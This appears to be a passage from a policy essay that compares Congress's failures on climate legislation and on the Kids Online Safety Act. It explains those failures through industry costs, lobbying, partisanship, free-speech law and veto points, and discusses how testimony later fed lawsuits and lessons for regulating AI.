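**Concentrated costs.** In December 2020 Congress did pass a climate law, which ordered an 85 per cent cut, over about 15 years, in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that are also powerful greenhouse gases. Members of both parties supported the cut, and so did the main American manufacturers, which had substitutes to sell. Coal companies facing limits on carbon dioxide had no such substitute. Since both measures addressed climate change, the difference in cost to industry probably explains much of the difference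 in outcome. The pattern was similar for social media. Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to delete intimate images on request, and doing so costs them little. A duty of care could cost Meta more, by forcing it to redesign features that keep people using its apps.

**Organised opposition.** Companies facing large costs also pay for lobbying, so this explanation is hard to separate from the last one. In April 1998 Representative George Miller told the House about a leaked industry plan to fight the Kyoto treaty (Congressional Record, *Industrial Group Plans to Battle Climate Treaty*, 1998). The Senate had voted 95 to 0 nine months earlier, so the plan could not have caused that vote. Zuckerberg met John Thune, the Senate majority leader, in March 2026 (photograph in Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). What they discussed is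 not public. Some of the bill's most persistent opponents, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, have no product to protect.

Partisan division explains climate policy after 2009 much better than before. Eight House Republicans voted for the Waxman–Markey bill, but no Republican in either chamber voted for the 2022 law. Partisan division can't explain the unanimous vote of 1997, and it hardly applies to the Kids Online Safety Act, which 91 senators supported. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of climate floor speeches from 1996 to 2015, finds that news and outside events influenced what members talked about, for better and for worse. Members can talk more about a problem without their parties getting any closer to agreeing on what to do.

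**Disagreement on the remedy** is the most direct reason the children's bill failed in 2026, because each chamber had approved some version of it, at least in committee. Some members wanted other remedies. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that Representative Erin Houchin wanted a minimum age for social media. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin wanted to let more victims of sexual exploitation sue platforms, and got a bill to do this into an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill.

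People alarmed about the climate also disagree with one another. On 19 November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill that would speed up permits for power plants and data centres. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that Sheldon Whitehouse, who has given hundreds of Senate speeches on climate change, helped write the bill, while the Sierra Club opposed it. Supporters expect it to speed up solar and wind projects, but critics expect it to lead to more gas plants.

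**Free-speech law.** The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting most speech, and American courts apply it strictly. In 2023 a federal judge relied on it to block a California law on the design of websites for children. Mullin (2026), in the Techdirt article *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, makes a related objection to the House package. He argues that many companies will check every user's age to limit their legal risk, even though the package's section on children's safety says it does not require this. Europe and Britain also protect speech but give governments more room to regulate platforms, and both passed broad laws. Free-speech law therefore explains a good deal of why American law on social media has been slow or weak, but it does not explain the same problem with climate change.

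These explanations would matter less in a legislature with fewer places to block a bill. The British House of Commons approved legally binding climate targets by 463 to 3 in October 2008, with the government and main opposition party both in favour. In Washington, coal-state senators could stop the 2009 climate bill, and House leaders could ignore a children's online safety bill that almost the whole Senate supported.

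### How testimony helped courts and other countries

Defenders of hearings can argue that it is too narrow to judge a hearing by whether the same Congress passes a law. Statements to Congress remain on the record, and lawyers can use them years later. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on children in November 2021, a month after Haugen testified. When dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, their complaint quoted its executives' statements to Congress as examples of misleading the public.

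Meta agreed to settle with most states in August 2026. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that Meta would pay up to about $17 billion and restrict how minors use Facebook and Instagram, if a court approves. The settlement could change children's experience of those apps more than some statutes would, but it binds only one company. Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) reports that Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother who has campaigned since her 11-year-old daughter died in 2021, welcomed the settlement but still wants a law covering all social media companies.

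Haugen also testified to committees of the British and European parliaments in the autumn of 2021. Both parliaments were already working on bills, so she could show legislators what a company's own researchers knew while there was still time to amend the text.

Newspapers had published many of the Facebook documents before the hearing, and the *New York Times* had reported the 1998 climate plan before Miller described it to the House. The leaks therefore deserve much of the credit. A hearing adds evidence when executives have to answer questions about such documents, because lawyers can later compare their answers with what the company knew.

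### Social media as a reason to act early on AI

Blumenthal compared AI with social media when he opened the hearing with Altman in May 2023. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he said, and it now had a duty to act on AI before the dangers became real. The comparison appeals to members of both parties, partly because it lets them admit a shared failure without blaming one side.

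But acting early doesn't guarantee a good rule. Congress passed a law on the internet in 1996, when few Americans were online. The Supreme Court struck down the law's restrictions on indecent material the following year. Section 230 of the law survived and still protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Many of the senators who regret acting too late on social media are also trying to weaken Section 230.

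The Kids Online Safety Act also faced problems other than delay. Blumenthal had a written bill, a sympathetic public, grieving parents and 91 Senate votes, and still could not get it through the House. More hearings are likely in 2027. Democrats have made many promises to investigate technology companies, which Lau and colleagues are tracking, and Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Testing and audits of AI models should raise fewer free-speech objections than rules about what children see. But in their talks on AI, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar also discussed a duty of care, the clause that divided the House and Senate over social media.
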